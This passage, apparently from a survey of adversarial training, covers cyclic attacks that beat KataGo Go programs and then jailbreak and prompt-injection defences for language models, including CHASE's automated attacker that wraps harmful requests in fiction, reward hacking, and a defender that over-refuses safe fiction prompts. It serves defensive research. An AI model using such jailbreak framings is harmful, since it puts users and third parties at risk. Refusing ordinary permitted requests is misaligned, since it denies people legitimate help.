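All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks. Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local rule for judging groups of stones, and that the rule fails on large groups. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best professionals and won two of three games against professionals.

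The original opponent, which had trained only against a convolutional network, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This shows that the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. But the transformer had taken only 563 GPU-days to train, so the result is weak evidence of how much compute it would take to attack one trained as long as KataGo. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and found it the easiest target of all.

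Two positions on an 11 by 11 board show the instability. Black is winning in both. In the first, which contains a ring, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 2%. Increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate for the first position to 6.5%.

Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a hybrid of the two designs that other researchers found more robust on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable.

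### Variants of the same attack

Apart from the gift attack, every new opponent in the study used some form of the cyclic attack. Over the nine rounds, the ring moved around the board and the group inside it changed size and shape. One of the outside opponents left many of its own stones open to capture while it lured the program into a long, irregular ring. A person would recognise these as the same trick and, knowing how to stop one version, could almost certainly stop them all, but the networks had to learn each version separately.

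How similar two attacks seem to a person is a poor guide to how well a defence against one will work against the other, as with the two kinds of noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

Tseng and colleagues say that defences don't generalise efficiently and that training lacks diversity. The networks didn't learn the general idea of ring attacks even from many examples. Each round of training used a single opponent, which continued from the previous round's opponent. In three of the nine rounds the opponent made little progress, probably because it got stuck improving a poor strategy.

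The experiments don't show how much each gap contributes. A network that generalised better would need to train on fewer kinds of attack, and a more varied set of attacks might force it to learn what they have in common. Some evidence suggests that more training would help. Wu's second batch of attack positions took effect faster than his first, and Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each gain in win rate against the defended program than against the original. They think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

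Since attacks used most of the compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find them with less. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it.

### Go as evidence about other systems

These failures are especially informative because the rules of Go define a loss exactly, and amateurs know how to avoid this kind. KataGo's losses therefore can't be explained, as some errors on CIFAR-10 can, by an attack that changed the right answer. The attackers also had no access to KataGo's gradients.

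As their average play improved during training, both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison lost more often to the original opponent. This is good evidence that robustness doesn't come automatically with ability.

Other differences limit the comparison. An image attacker has to stay close to a given photograph, while a Go opponent can spend a hundred moves steering towards a very rare position where one mistake may lose the game. The opponents could also practise for as long as they liked against a frozen program, and an online service might detect or prevent such practice.

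The weakness may also come from self-play itself. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that tries to build rings, and Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause now that they have ruled out convolutional networks as the source. Image classifiers don't learn through self-play, so we can infer little about them from the cyclic weakness in particular. In both fields, though, a defence needs to be tested against attackers that have trained against it, as with the adaptive attacks on image defences.

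Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is out of reach in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. But they tested fairly simple defences and left out training methods aimed at hard-to-exploit strategies, which other researchers have used for poker and the board game Stratego. Repeated attack and defence had more success in *GPT-Red* (2026), where it steadily improved language models' results on held-out attacks, although some attackers there also settled on a narrow range of strategies.

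### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve at normal play. According to its training page, KataGo added a larger type of network in May 2024, and volunteers supplied a still larger one in April 2026. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the May 2024 type because running it would have taken extra engineering work. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo has since released transformer networks, and claims that they make fewer errors in complicated fights.

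Neither source reports results against newly trained opponents. Tseng and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect that stronger play or a transformer design alone will remove the weakness. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, based on an interview with Wu, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

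## Adversarial training of language models

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Developers can use adversarial training against both, but they first need to change it in several ways.

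### What changes from images to text

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's colour value by adding 2/255. The small steps of projected gradient descent therefore don't work on text, and the attacker has to choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ different strings of ten tokens, and the gradient gives only a rough indication of which ones to try.

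No norm captures "the same meaning" either. Inserting "not" changes one token and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation keeps the meaning and changes nearly every token. A limit of ten changed tokens would therefore allow the added "not" and rule out most translations.

The goal also differs from that in image classification, where a model should give the same answer before and after a perturbation. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model facing jailbreaks should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker's changes preserve the prompt's meaning. A model that refuses everything meets this goal but is useless, just as a network with a constant output is perfectly stable but useless. Researchers therefore also need to measure how often a model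 refuses harmless requests.

### Attacked texts and perturbed internal signals

One form of adversarial training uses attacked texts. The objective is the same as for images, except that the inner maximum runs over all the texts an attacker may produce from the original, such as the original followed by any ten tokens. To approximate this maximum, developers use gradients to find candidate token swaps, or have a second language model rewrite the text repeatedly. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training of language models takes an extremely large amount of computation, because searching among tokens is much harder than searching among pixel values.

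The other form perturbs the model's internal signals. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change gradually. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training, which adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the inner search maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta),$$

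and training then changes the weights to lower this value. Suppose the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.02 and the refusal a probability of 0.9, so the difference is −3.8. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the difference rises to 0.7, and training pushes it back down. A second term penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ordinary}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

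where $\theta_0$ are the weights before adversarial training. Latent adversarial training works similarly but perturbs signals deeper inside the network.

Perturbing embeddings takes far less computation than searching for adversarial texts. However, most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any token, so the model trains partly on inputs that nobody could type. The perturbations also start from a fixed list of prompts, which may not include the wording an attacker chooses.

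### Model size and compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied whether larger language models resist attacks better. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for up to six tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review is positive. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Their main attack uses gradients to help choose ten tokens, which it adds to the end of a text.

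Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words is longer, size made no difference. In a test of chat models that refuse harmful requests, larger models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already received safety training.

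Extra computation made the attacks stronger in a regular way. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. With $a=0.5$, for example, four times the compute doubles the odds of success, which raises a success rate of 10% to about 18%. A defence that holds against today's attacks may therefore fail when attackers can afford more compute.

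In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean texts. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more compute in total because each round used more.

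These gains carried over to some new attacks better than to others. Models of every size also resisted a weaker attack that chooses its tokens without gradients. When the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones kept less. The training did not reliably protect any model when the tokens came at the beginning, much as the defended Go programs lost to new versions of a familiar attack.

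Howe and colleagues also calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender trains for longer. When they plotted the attacker's compute against the defender's on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that a defender who uses four times as much compute forces the attacker to use only twice as much. The slope was even lower for attacks absent from training.

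However, larger models started from a better position, and if this trend continues, attacking a very large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, tested mostly against one attack. A more efficient form of adversarial training, such as perturbing a model's internal signals, might also change the slopes.

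### Prompts missing from the training data

A model that withstands optimised attack strings may still answer a harmful request that someone has reworded or translated. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the training data. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss on each prompt, averaged over all the prompts people might write. Existing methods search hard for the worst perturbation of each training prompt, but start from only a small set of prompts. A translated request is a new prompt rather than a small perturbation of one in that set.

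Hu and colleagues' solution, distributional adversarial training, uses a generator to supply more training data, as the best CIFAR-10 defences do. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. Their generator is a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can start with a harmful answer and generate prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to defend. They then trained that model on these prompts, with the prompts' embeddings perturbed.

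They also prove that the average loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the average on real ones if the worst-case loss never exceeds $M$ and the total variation distance between generated and real prompts for a given answer is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. But $\varepsilon$ is unknown for natural language, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution, so the bound gives no guarantee for the trained models.

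The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. In the fifth column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of safe but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered. MixAT, an earlier method, combines attacked texts with perturbed embeddings.

| Training | Optimised strings | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Safe prompts answered |
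|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, distributional training lowered the combined success rate of the five attacks to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. Neither generated prompts nor perturbed embeddings alone gave this protection. The choice of prompts also mattered. A model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective, when both answered safe prompts equally often.

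The comparison favours the new method, because the attack with generated prompts creates them in the same way as the training data. On the other four attacks, MixAT did about as well or slightly better. The main comparison also leaves out translation and rewording in the past tense, the two failures Hu and colleagues set out to explain. The results are good evidence that wider coverage protects against prompts from the same generator, but weaker evidence that it protects against rewordings in general.

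### Word swaps and inserted text

Researchers who study chat models have to rely on a judge, often another language model, to decide whether an answer is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid this by studying models that score texts. Retrievers and rerankers score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models score the quality of a chat model's answers. An attack succeeds if, for instance, an irrelevant passage ranks first.

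The researchers compared several kinds of adversarial training, including simple edits such as deleted words, swaps chosen with gradients, perturbed embeddings, and inserted sentences or queries. For most of the text changes, they added a penalty that applies when the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2 .$$

For rerankers, little of the protection carried over. The number of edits is an average that counts each failed attack as 512 edits. An inserted sentence counts as a successful attack if it raises the score of a relevant passage by any amount.

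| Training | Word swaps: success rate | Word swaps: edits needed | Inserted sentence: success rate | Inserted query: success rate | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% | 3.1% | 61.5 |
| Word swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% | 3.0% | 61.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% | 3.3% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

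Training on word swaps nearly tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed but did not help against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that attack but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. In reward models, however, training on inserted text also helped against swaps, more than training on perturbed embeddings did. Swap attacks succeeded often partly because the search was very large, with 256 candidate texts at each of up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller searches can make models look more robust than they are.

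Combining the methods gave broad protection without lowering ranking quality. It also helped with reward hacking, in which a chat model learns during training to give answers that score well without being good. Chat models trained with the more robust reward models changed less from their starting point. Another language model judged their answers better in about 46% of comparisons and those of the ordinarily trained models better in 39 to 43%, with the rest tied.

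### Automatically discovered attacks

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, report much broader carry-over. They trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that another, Llama 3.1 8B, would answer them. The attacker saw no examples of known jailbreaks and learned only from a reward,

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}} .$$

The first factor measures how specific and convincing the answer is, and is zero for a refusal. The second measures how well the answer serves the original request. Because the factors multiply, the attacker gains little by turning the request into a harmless one. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the rewrites that had worked.

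They tested the defender on five known attack methods that neither model had trained on. The average score, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (fully harmful answer), fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. When they repeated the training with attacks from a single known method, PAIR, the reduction was only 28.6%. Two further rounds of attack and defence increased the original reduction to 76%.

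These results are compatible with those for text scoring. The attacker mainly learned to place requests in fictional settings, and several of the known attacks also change how a request is framed, though they search for the new wording in different ways. Word swaps and inserted text have much less in common. Most of the gain disappeared for attacks that did not resemble the attacker's. Responses to translated requests hardly improved on one set of prompts and became more harmful on the other, where the average score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. PAIR, which adjusts its wording after each refusal, lost only 20 to 28% of its effect.

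### Refusals of harmless requests

The CHASE defender became more robust, but it also came to refuse many safe requests. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, for example because they use a violent word figuratively. The defender answered 44.4% of them. It answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but only 24% of those with figurative language and 8% of those set in games or fiction. It had apparently learned to treat a fictional setting as a sign of an attack.

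Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this may be worth accepting, since most real-world jailbreaks involve pretending, but it would make the model a poor assistant for a novelist. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mainly because its reasoning got weaker. Part of the 43.2% improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general rather than from recognising attacks.

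Tests with ordinary prompts can miss refusals of safe prompts. The same defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, despite its failures on XSTest. With a sample of that size, the true refusal rate on everyday requests could still be up to about 3%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, every form of adversarial training also reduced the share of safe prompts answered. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 75% to 46% with their own method and to 39% with MixAT. They can make this drop smaller by giving more weight to the term that preserves ordinary behaviour, but the model then loses some robustness.

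The spam filters and text-scoring models mostly kept their performance, probably in part because they had a correct answer to learn for every attacked text. A chat model trained against jailbreaks instead learns to refuse, and it can easily refuse too often.

### Prompt injection

The correct response to a prompt injection is to ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task, so over-refusal should be less of a problem. Gemini, Google's language model, can use tools to reach a user's data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that some of these tools need access to untrusted data, where an attacker can hide instructions. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on adversarial data and reports that this significantly improved their defences against such attacks. It also uses separate models to detect malicious instructions and adds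 safeguards to the system around the model.

OpenAI has automated the search for new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to mislead a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise its attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. The company gives no success rates before or after this training, so outsiders can't judge the gain. It thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Gavish takes a similar view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026). OpenAI also combines adversarial training with other safeguards, which, like the members of an ensemble, help most when they fail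 on different attacks.

In *ToolHazard* (2026), training a small model on three injection strategies reduced the success rate of three unseen strategies from 37.2% to 26.9%. Training on all six reduced it to 25.5%, so training on the first three had already produced most of the achievable reduction. Even then, more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Chen and colleagues report the largest improvement, from a change in the loss combined with stronger attacks in training. An earlier defended model, Meta-SecAlign, learned to prefer a correct response $y_w$ to the attacker's intended response $y_l$, measured relative to the same model before training. On an injected text $x'$, its loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ compares how strongly the two versions of the model favour the correct response:

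$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the undefended model. Because the undefended model follows the injected instructions, the loss rewards the model in training merely for being better than a very insecure one. SecPO instead computes $\pi_0$ on the clean text, where the undefended model behaves correctly.

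Suppose the undefended model favours the attacker's response by 9 to 1 on the injected text and the correct response by 99 to 1 on the clean text. After some training, the new model favours the correct response by 9 to 1 on the injected text. With $\beta=1$, the old loss gives this example a weight of $1/82$, or about 0.01, in the next update, so training on it nearly stops. The SecPO loss gives it a weight of $11/12$, or about 0.92, so training continues.

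Chen and colleagues had a language model make up to 240 attempts at each injection and trained their model on the strongest. They tested the model, which is based on Qwen3.6-27B, on AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for agents. An adaptive attack that was not used in training, with 800 attempts per task, succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Adversarial training cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The model showed no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

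The tests assume that the model is told which text is untrusted and that the attacker can't see its weights. Chen and colleagues also ran the attacks themselves. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported attack success rates below 10% in their own tests with fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks later raised the rate above 95%. SecPO was already tested against adaptive attacks, so its result is stronger evidence, but attackers who study this particular model may still find better ones.
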